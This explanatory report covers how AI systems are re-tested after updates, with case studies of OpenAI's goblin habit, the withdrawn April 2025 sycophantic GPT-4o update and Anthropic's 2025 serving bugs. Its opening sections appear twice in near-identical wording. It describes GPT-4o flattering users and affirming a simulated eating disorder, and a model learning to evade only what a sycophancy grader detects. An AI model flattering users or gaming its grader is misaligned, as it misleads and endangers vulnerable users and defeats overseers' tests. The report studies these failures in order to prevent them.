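# How AI systems are re-verified after updates: test suites, release decisions and the teams responsible

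## What is checked after an update, and by whom

Re-verification means testing an AI system again after a change to find out whether the earlier evidence about its safety and quality still holds. It is needed because most systems change after release. Developers retrain them, rewrite their instructions, alter the software that runs them and attach new tools. A change meant for one part of a system can also affect another.

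OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case in which a reward meant for one ChatGPT personality also affected responses outside it. Until March 2026, users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained with a reward for playful language. The reward happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched in late 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". When OpenAI tracked the habit through training, mentions without the Nerdy instructions grew at nearly the same relative rate as mentions with them. Part of the likely explanation is that developers reuse a model's outputs as training data, so a habit rewarded in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March, but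 GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and mentions of goblins increased again in that model, which never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to limit such mentions.

Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to count the mentions. No drop in test scores had revealed the problem. Nobody had written a test for goblins, and there was no obvious reason to write one.

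### Assurance, verification, validation, regression

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system meets stated requirements in a stated use. Verification is testing the system against those requirements, and validation is checking whether the requirements match what people need from the system. ChatGPT could have passed verification despite its goblins because no requirement mentioned them; the complaints reflected a failure of validation. In software engineering, a regression is behaviour that was acceptable before an update but not after it. A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a team reruns after each update, comparing the results with the previous version's.

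With ordinary software, passing a test suite comes close to proving that the software works under the conditions tested. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argue in *AI Assurance* that tests cannot do this for systems built on language models, because the same evaluation can return different scores on different days and a cloud provider may replace the underlying model without the customer changing anything. They recommend using tests to reduce risk by narrowing the range of likely behaviour, setting limits beyond which the system should not run, and letting evidence accumulate. This seems right, but if testing never proves that a system works, somebody has to decide when there has been enough of it, a drawback they say less about.

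### What can change

An update here means any change that can alter an AI system's behaviour. Retraining is the obvious kind, and the only one in the table that gives the model new weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.

| What changes | Example | The model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, or a new model behind the same name | Change |
| System prompt | A new line in the standing instructions that precede every conversation | Stay the same |
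| Reasoning settings | A lower limit on how long the model works before answering | Stay the same |
| Serving code | New software for grouping requests or routing them between models | Stay the same |
| Tools | Permission to search the web or run programs | Stay the same |
| Retrieved data | New documents, or a new method of searching them | Stay the same |
| Safeguards | A stricter classifier, the filter that screens requests or answers | Stay the same |

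Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, is a borderline case. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) classes this form of compression with changes to the model, but the company that hosts a model can apply it without the developer. Abraham and Bucknall found that one host, Together AI, discloses the precision at which it serves OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, which serves the same weights, does not.

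A system's behaviour can change even when its model's weights stay the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced only the retriever, the component that fetches documents for a model to read. On HotpotQA, a set of test questions, a newer retriever called BGE failed to find any relevant passage for 143 questions on which the old keyword search had succeeded. The system had already been getting 119 of these wrong, so the lost passages had no visible effect there, but all 24 of its correct answers became wrong. With another retriever, E5, the system lost the relevant passages for 35 questions it had previously answered correctly, and got 33 of them wrong.

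Some changes come with no new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the system lets last month's test result count as evidence today. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that memory features already in wide use weaken the assumption that the system stays fixed, because it adapts to experience after its release.

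Other updates change the model but keep its name. The identifier "deepseek-chat", which programmers use to reach the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model, pointed to a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering a request was the one described in the published safety evaluation. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports the same result for thirteen developers and hosts. Both studies used public documents, so they show what outsiders can check but not how good companies' internal records are.

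Rerunning every test after every prompt edit would be wasteful. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, with thresholds still to be settled. A measurable shift in capability or refusals would call for full re-evaluation. A drift in answers to a large fixed set of prompts would call for updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a classifier or routing rule would call for a logged disclosure. They designed the scheme for regulators, but a verification team faces much the same choice. For such a team, the last trigger is probably the weak point, because a component change that is only logged may be the one that breaks something.

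## What is checked after an update, and by whom

Re-verification means testing an AI system again after a change to find out whether earlier evidence about its safety and quality still holds. It is needed because developers usually change systems after release by retraining them, rewriting their instructions, altering the software that runs them or attaching new tools, and a change meant for one part of a system can affect another.

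A mostly harmless case comes from OpenAI's ChatGPT, which offered users a personality called "Nerdy" until March 2026. OpenAI trained the model for this personality with a reward for playful language, and the reward happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other third appeared in responses without that personality, and when OpenAI tracked the habit through training, mentions without the Nerdy instructions grew at nearly the same relative rate as mentions with them. Part of the explanation is that OpenAI reuses the model's outputs as training data, so a verbal habit rewarded in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI withdrew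 the personality in March, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and mentions of goblins increased again in that model, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to curb these mentions.

Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins in its responses asked colleagues to count them. These reports, rather than a drop in a test score, revealed the problem. Nobody had written a test for goblins, and there was no obvious reason to write one.

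### Assurance, verification, validation, regression

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets stated requirements in a stated use. Verification is testing the system against those requirements. Validation is checking whether the requirements fit what people need from the system. ChatGPT could have passed verification despite its goblins, because no requirement mentioned them; the complaints pointed to a failure of validation. A regression is behaviour that was acceptable before an update but not after it. (The term comes from software engineering and is unrelated to regression in statistics.) A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a team reruns after each update, comparing the results with the previous version's.

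With ordinary software, a passing test suite comes close to proof for the conditions it covers. In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argue that tests cannot provide this for systems built on language models. The same evaluation can return different scores on different days, and a cloud provider may replace the underlying model without the customer changing anything. They recommend treating testing as a way to reduce risk, by narrowing the range of likely behaviour, setting limits beyond which the system should not run, and gathering evidence over time. This seems right, but it means somebody has to decide how much testing is enough.

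### What can change

An update here means any change that can alter the system's behaviour. Retraining is the obvious kind, and the only one in the table that changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.

| What changes | Example | The model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, or a new model behind the same name | Change |
| System prompt | A new line in the standing instructions that precede every conversation | Stay the same |
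| Reasoning settings | A lower limit on how long the model works before answering | Stay the same |
| Serving code | New software for grouping requests or routing them between models | Stay the same |
| Tools | Permission to search the web or run programs | Stay the same |
| Retrieved data | New documents, or a new method of searching them | Stay the same |
| Safeguards | A stricter classifier, the filter that screens requests or answers | Stay the same |

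Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) class it as a change to the model, but a company that only hosts the model can apply it without the developer's involvement. They found that one host, Together AI, discloses the precision at which it serves OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120b. Another host, Groq, does not disclose the precision it uses for the same model.

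A system's behaviour can change even when the model's weights do not. *RAGFlip* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced only the retriever, the component that fetches documents for a model to read. On HotpotQA, a set of test questions, a newer retriever called BGE had no relevant passage among its first ten results for 143 questions on which the old keyword search had found one. The system had already been getting 119 of those questions wrong, so losing the passage did no visible damage there. It had answered the other 24 correctly, and all 24 answers became wrong. With a second retriever, E5, 33 of the 35 previously correct answers whose passages were lost became wrong.

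An AI system can change without a new version being released. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the system is frozen, a test result from last month can still count as evidence today. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out that memory features already in wide use weaken the assumption that the system stays fixed, because it keeps adapting after release.

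Some updates change the model but not its name. The identifier "deepseek-chat", which programmers use to access the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model, pointed to a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering a request was the one in the published safety evaluation. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports a similar finding for 13 developers and hosts. Both studies are based on public documents, so they show what outsiders can check but not how good a company's internal records are.

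Rerunning every check after every prompt edit would be wasteful. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, whose thresholds are not yet settled. A marked shift in capability or refusals would require full re-evaluation, a drift in answers to a large fixed set of prompts would require new documentation, and a change to a component such as a classifier or routing rule would require a logged disclosure. They designed the scheme for regulators, but a verification team faces much the same choice. A log entry may be too little for a component change, though, because the retriever in the *RAGFlip* experiment was also a component.

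### The cycle

Re-verification starts with a record of the exact configuration, made before any test runs. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists what the record should include: the checkpoint (a saved set of weights), any adapter (a small trained add-on), the prompt, the safety classifier and the reward model. Without this record, the team can mistake a fault introduced by an adapter for an ordinary limitation of the model and repair the wrong thing. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that a tester can later confirm that the served version matches the tested one bit for bit.

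The next step is to choose the tests. An incident-derived test recreates the conditions of a failure seen in use to check whether the fault has come back. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, guidance from the developer of the Claude models, calls for the team that owned an incident to write a test for it, which then stays in the suite. These tests cover only what has already gone wrong. An edge-case test covers a rare or extreme situation within the intended use, which random sampling would mostly miss: if a situation arises once in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a one-in-ten chance of containing it. A sample of ordinary use, unlike hand-picked cases, can be used to estimate how often things go wrong for real users. Such a sample would also have revealed the goblin mentions if anyone had compared word counts between versions.

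A fixed test suite becomes less informative over time because developers who see the same tests before every release end up fitting the system to them, deliberately or not. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, therefore pairs a persistent regression set with a fresh set of requests from changed conditions.

The team then runs the old and new versions on the same cases, with the same graders and tools. Reusing the old version's stored scores saves work but is risky, since the test software may have changed since then. A first comparison can be crude. *RADE* counts the share of requests on which the type of outcome changed, such as from answering to abstaining, or from escalating to authorising an action. Such a change may be an improvement, so the count only identifies requests that need review. It also misses cases where both versions answer but the new answer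 is wrong and the old one was right.

A release gate blocks an update until it passes stated tests or a named person approves it. Badagi and colleagues propose gates after every change to code, model or prompt. Anthropic recommends a similar gate for the files that steer a coding agent, with any edit that lowers the pass rate going to review before it joins the shared code. Some developers also present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

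Once an update is approved for release, the team gives it to a small share of users first, in a staged rollout, while watching for problems and keeping the previous version ready. Rollback restores the earlier behaviour only if it restores the prompt and the classifier along with the weights, which is another reason to make the record at the start. The team turns failures that appear in use into tests for the next update. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes teams without such tests as stuck in a loop, catching problems only in production, where fixing one failure creates others.

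### A better score with fifty new failures

Suppose a suite has 1,000 cases and the old version passes 800. The new version fixes 70 of the 200 failures but fails 50 of the cases that used to pass, so it passes 800 + 70 − 50 = 820.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 750 | 50 |
| Old version fails | 70 | 130 |

The score rises from 80% to 82% because the update fixes 70 cases and breaks 50. A release note could truthfully report an improvement, but the product is worse for users who rely on those 50 cases. The kind of regression may matter more than the number. If the 70 repairs fix untidy formatting and three of the 50 regressions are wrong drug doses, the update should not go out.

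Yan, Xiong and colleagues, working on image classifiers at Amazon, introduced the term "negative flip" in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) for a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting points, both reached 78.3% accuracy but disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would make 5.2% of cases newly wrong without improving overall accuracy. Even an upgrade from a much weaker network made 3% of cases newly wrong.

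The rate is defined in two ways. Yan and colleagues divide the flips by all cases, which gives 50/1,000, or 5%, in the example above. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases the old model got right, which gives 50/800, or 6.25%. They studied small open language models, including two generations of the Qwen family. The older Qwen model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while the newer and generally better one named the howler monkey. They looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would predict flips without anyone knowing the right answers, but no single sign worked across tasks and updates. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model repaired some flips but often lost correct answers from the new one. For now, finding the flips seems to require running the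 cases.

### Outputs vary, and graders err

With a generative model, each pass or fail in the table is closer to a draw from a distribution than a settled fact. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on a standard set of 500 programming tasks, with ten runs of the whole set for each configuration. Scores from single runs of the same configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature, the parameter that controls randomness, to zero did not eliminate the variation. A two-point gain after an update could therefore be chance if each version was run only once. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt but only 15.5% on all five of five attempts, and the second figure is often the relevant one for a safety requirement.

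McNemar's test is a standard check on paired results. It sets aside the 880 cases where the two versions agree and calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 would be by chance. Here that probability is about 0.07, so even the improvement is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) applies this test to coding agents and notes that it treats each outcome as fixed, so it cannot show how much the results would differ if the runs were repeated.

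Testing each version only once can miss much of what an update changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each to two versions of Llama, Meta's open model. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher overall, but its answers reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worsened on 10.3%. Performance fell in physics and rose in law, economics and psychology. A single run of each version missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%), and 83 of the 329 changes it flagged were noise. The models were small and the work is by one author, so the exact shares may not carry over to larger systems. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for fairly dependable results.

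Grading adds a second source of error. Most outputs are free text, and teams often have another language model mark them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between rejecting a correct answer and accepting an incorrect one. In its worked example, the grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. The expected score is then 0.9 × (true pass rate) + 0.3 × (true failure rate). A version that truly passes 80% of cases scores 78%, and one that truly passes 82% scores 79.2%, so a two-point gain appears as a gain of 1.2 points. A team that knows these error rates can correct the score by subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.6. To estimate the rates, it needs people to mark a sample of the answers too.

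Grading mistakes distort the count of individual flips far more than they distort the average. If that grader scored the 1,000 cases above, and its mistakes on the old and new answers were independent, it would flag about 128 negative flips, of which only about 32 would be real. In practice, a grader probably repeats its mistakes on similar answers, which would remove some of the false alarms. A person still has to read the flagged cases before anyone acts on them.

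Model graders can err mostly in one direction. In a human check of answers to legal questions, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that the model grader agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It rejected answers that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted answers that people rejected in only 0.9%. People make grading mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that calibrating a grader against their marks therefore measures its agreement with them rather than its accuracy.

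### Who does the checking

The verification team tests a changed system against its requirements and reports whether the evidence still holds. A red team attacks the system to find failures that nobody has listed yet. Live monitoring tracks the released version in use, so it detects a fault only after it has reached someone. An auditor checks whether the tests and decisions happened as the organisation claims, and whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

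In a small company one person may do several of these jobs, and organisations differ on how independent testers should be from builders. A verification team needs stable tests to compare versions, whereas a red team needs new attacks to stay useful. Problems that the red team and the monitors find can then be added to the regression suite. Outside auditors have the hardest job. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms of service that restrict benchmarking, either outright or through clauses against competing products that could plausibly cover it.

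## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Complaints began almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more worrying case, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations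 celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT provided them.

OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because a faster switch might have made the service unstable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

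Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. They give its internal name as GG and that of the withdrawn version as HH. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying". Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates rather than only the latest. If GG was already too agreeable, comparing HH with it would have measured only the additional flattery, which is a weakness of regression testing in general.

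### Which checks could stop the launch

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 review includes blocking evaluations, which an update must pass before release, and tracking evaluations, which show the developer how a behaviour is changing but cannot by themselves stop a launch. It also includes checks that informed the decision but had no fixed pass mark.

| Check | What it covered | Role in the launch decision |
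|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Blocking |
| Hallucination and deception tests | False statements and misleading behaviour | Mostly tracking |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared datasets | Evidence of usefulness |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it | Advice |
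| Small A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Evidence that users liked it |

For models that might have dangerous new capabilities, OpenAI added tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and red teaming.

No test in this process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. This was therefore a failure of verification, unlike the goblin case, where no requirement mentioned the behavior. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the deployment process. A sycophancy test was possible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

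The A/B tests were a poor substitute because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the model's training. A model that learns to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved. The way OpenAI chose among candidate versions may have made this worse. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions, narrowed them to a handful using intelligence and safety scores, and then compared how real users responded to those. One version, HH, stood out because people preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

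### Changes that looked good separately

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI first trained a base model on examples of good responses. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. Engineers tested many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model.

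The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal from user ratings probably contributed, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

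Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the primary signal scores a candid answer 10 points above a flattering one. Each of three proposed changes shifts the total score 4 points towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 6 points with one change and by 2 with two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 2, and training begins to reinforce it. A team that checked only which answer scored higher would have approved each change alone and any two together. If it had also recorded the margin, it would have seen the candid answer's lead fall from 10 points to 6 after a single change.

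The combined candidate therefore needs its own tests. Ten changes can be combined in 1,023 ways, far too many to try, but the team only has to test the combination it plans to release. OpenAI did evaluate its combined model, so testing the combination is not enough by itself. The final tests must also cover behaviour that none of the separate changes was supposed to affect, such as flattery, which people working on memory or fresher data had no obvious reason to measure.

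Finding the cause afterwards is harder. A team can remove one change at a time and retest, but in the example above removing any of the three would fix the problem, so no one change is solely responsible. Explanations of the real case differ on whether there was a single cause. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff found a similar cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. In its 2 May account, OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes. It published no experiment that separates their effects.

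### The warning and the decision

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts before the launch, but accounts conflict on how clearly they expressed them. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*, describe a more specific warning from the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

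Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results. If the warning was vague, OpenAI mainly needed better tests, but if experts had already identified the problem, it also needed to give somebody the authority to hold the release.

OpenAI considered withholding the update because of subjective doubts, despite its good evaluations and A/B results, but decided to launch it. It later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered the decision to trust metrics over the vibe checks the biggest miss of the episode. Neither OpenAI nor the *Times* reporters say who made that decision.

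There is a good case for letting a qualitative warning block a release. Automated tests cover only what somebody thought to measure, while an experienced tester can notice a problem that no test was written to catch. A hold delays an improvement by a few days, whereas a bad release can reach hundreds of millions of people, and a rollback cannot undo the conversations they have already had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those cases span a much longer period than HH's few days in service, so they don't measure the harm from this update, but they show that more than annoyance is at stake.

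The objection is that such a rule makes releases slow and arbitrary. Suppose ten testers each have a 10% chance of finding a good update slightly off. If their reactions are independent, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so giving every tester a veto would delay most good updates. Developers who hear only that a model feels off do not know what to fix or when they have fixed it. Expert taste can also differ from what users want. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, some users found it cold, and by October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer model was not connecting with people.

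This seems to be a decisive argument against letting one person veto a release, but a much weaker one against a short delay. In a few days, people could have given HH and GG the same bad plans and false claims and counted how often each model endorsed them. In the goblin case, colleagues checked a researcher's impression with a similar count. If the count were inconclusive, a named person could decide and record the reasons. After the incident, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good, but it did not specify how strong a signal would have to be or who would judge it.

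### What OpenAI promised and what followed

On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec. It would explain the known limitations of future updates, even when the changes were subtle, and in some cases have volunteers try a model first in an "alpha" phase. Some of these changes are visible in OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

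OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) contains the most direct follow-up on sycophancy. OpenAI scored model responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145, its successor gpt-5-main scored 0.052, and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

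These improvements are large, but they are measured against the latest GPT-4o, and the card gives no score for the version that OpenAI withdrew. The version that caused an incident should fail a test derived from it, but without that score outsiders cannot tell whether the withdrawn version fails this one. Using a sycophancy score in training also makes similar scores weaker evidence afterwards, because the model may learn to avoid only what the grader detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the related worry that training against blatant flattery leaves subtler forms that users do not recognise.

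OpenAI did later test an older version for two related problems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The August version of the default model gave acceptable responses in 50.7% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27.3% of the mental-health cases. The October version reached 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores do not represent performance in ordinary use.

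By November both tests were part of the review before deployment, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant even though it did slightly worse on both than the October model, though better than the August one. OpenAI also released later versions of ChatGPT's everyday model with lower scores on some tests. The figures below give the share of the model's messages that complied with policy in conversations with a simulated user that reacts to the model's replies.

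| Release | Test | Previous model | New model | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm | 0.976 | 0.924 | Regression |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Emotional reliance | 0.995 | 0.963 | Not statistically significant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | Statistically significant regression |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update, all cite as a reason for confidence online tests that showed no increase in the relevant undesirable responses. In April 2025, too, good results from real users had outweighed a warning from another source. The newer online tests are better evidence because they measure particular unsafe responses rather than general approval.

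OpenAI's small A/B tests are still weak at detecting rare problems, and the company acknowledges that they leave wide error bars. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 10,000 people would include about seven of them, so even if the model handled such users noticeably worse, the measured difference could easily be due to chance.

These system cards set no score below which a launch would stop, so a reader cannot tell from the results whether a test can block a launch or only tracks performance. The results do not prove that OpenAI's promise to block launches was empty. A small drop need not stop a release, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on self-harm than the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 0.839 in the same comparison. A candidate that failed the review might also leave no public trace, because system cards accompany models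 that OpenAI released.

The evidence on the other promises is mixed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports hallucination rates and, using A/B traffic from before release, estimates that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time. So OpenAI now uses A/B tests to check for misbehaviour as well as approval. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes forecasts of misbehaviour based on simulated ChatGPT traffic, a method OpenAI had already tried experimentally for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block even internal use. The August 2026 card scores the smaller updates of May and June separately, a clear improvement on the unannounced change of April 2025. The cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant mention no volunteer alpha phase.

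The system cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and the August 2026 update have no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but outsiders can't tell from these cards whether ChatGPT's everyday model has become more or less flattering since GPT-5.

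## Faults in Claude's serving and product code, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI caused the GPT-4o incident by retraining its model. Anthropic has twice faced weeks of complaints that Claude had become worse, but the model's weights were not the cause either time. In August and September 2025, the faults were in the serving code, which receives a request, runs the model on it and returns the answer. In March and April 2026, they were in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which passes the user's requests to the model and decides what to send with each one. Nearly everything known about the causes comes from Anthropic, whose accounts are unusually specific about dates and failed checks.

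### Three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells access both directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. A change to the serving code can therefore work on one chip or service and fail on another. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in time.

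| Fault | Dates | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 to 28 August on Opus, to 2 September on Sonnet | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Faulty token selection | From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) to 4 September on Haiku, 12 September on Opus | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

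Some short requests were misrouted to servers that Anthropic had set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and got worse answers. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests there, and the share of requests misrouted peaked two days later. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message reached the wrong server would probably stay on it. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. On Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, so a tester on either service would almost certainly have missed the fault.

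The corruption came from a speed optimisation on the TPU servers, which sometimes gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the change back and added an incident-derived test to its deployment process, which checks for unexpected characters.

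Anthropic may have had an earlier chance to stop this fault. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a status notice of 29 August that attributes poor answers from Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August to a rollout of serving software. Anthropic had already reversed the rollout for Opus 4.1 by then. The dates match those of the corruption, and if this was the same fault, it affected Sonnet 4 for five more days.

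A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the serving code discards the very unlikely ones and draws from the rest. The token-selection fault affected this second step. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU code occasionally lost the most probable token when the temperature was zero, because parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and gave different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug made approximate top-k, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, sometimes return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers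 of requests processed together.

Losing the most likely token can badly damage a model's output. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 90% and two poor alternatives have 6% and 4%. If the code drops the right one, the model picks one of the alternatives, with chances of 60% and 40%. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with the exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

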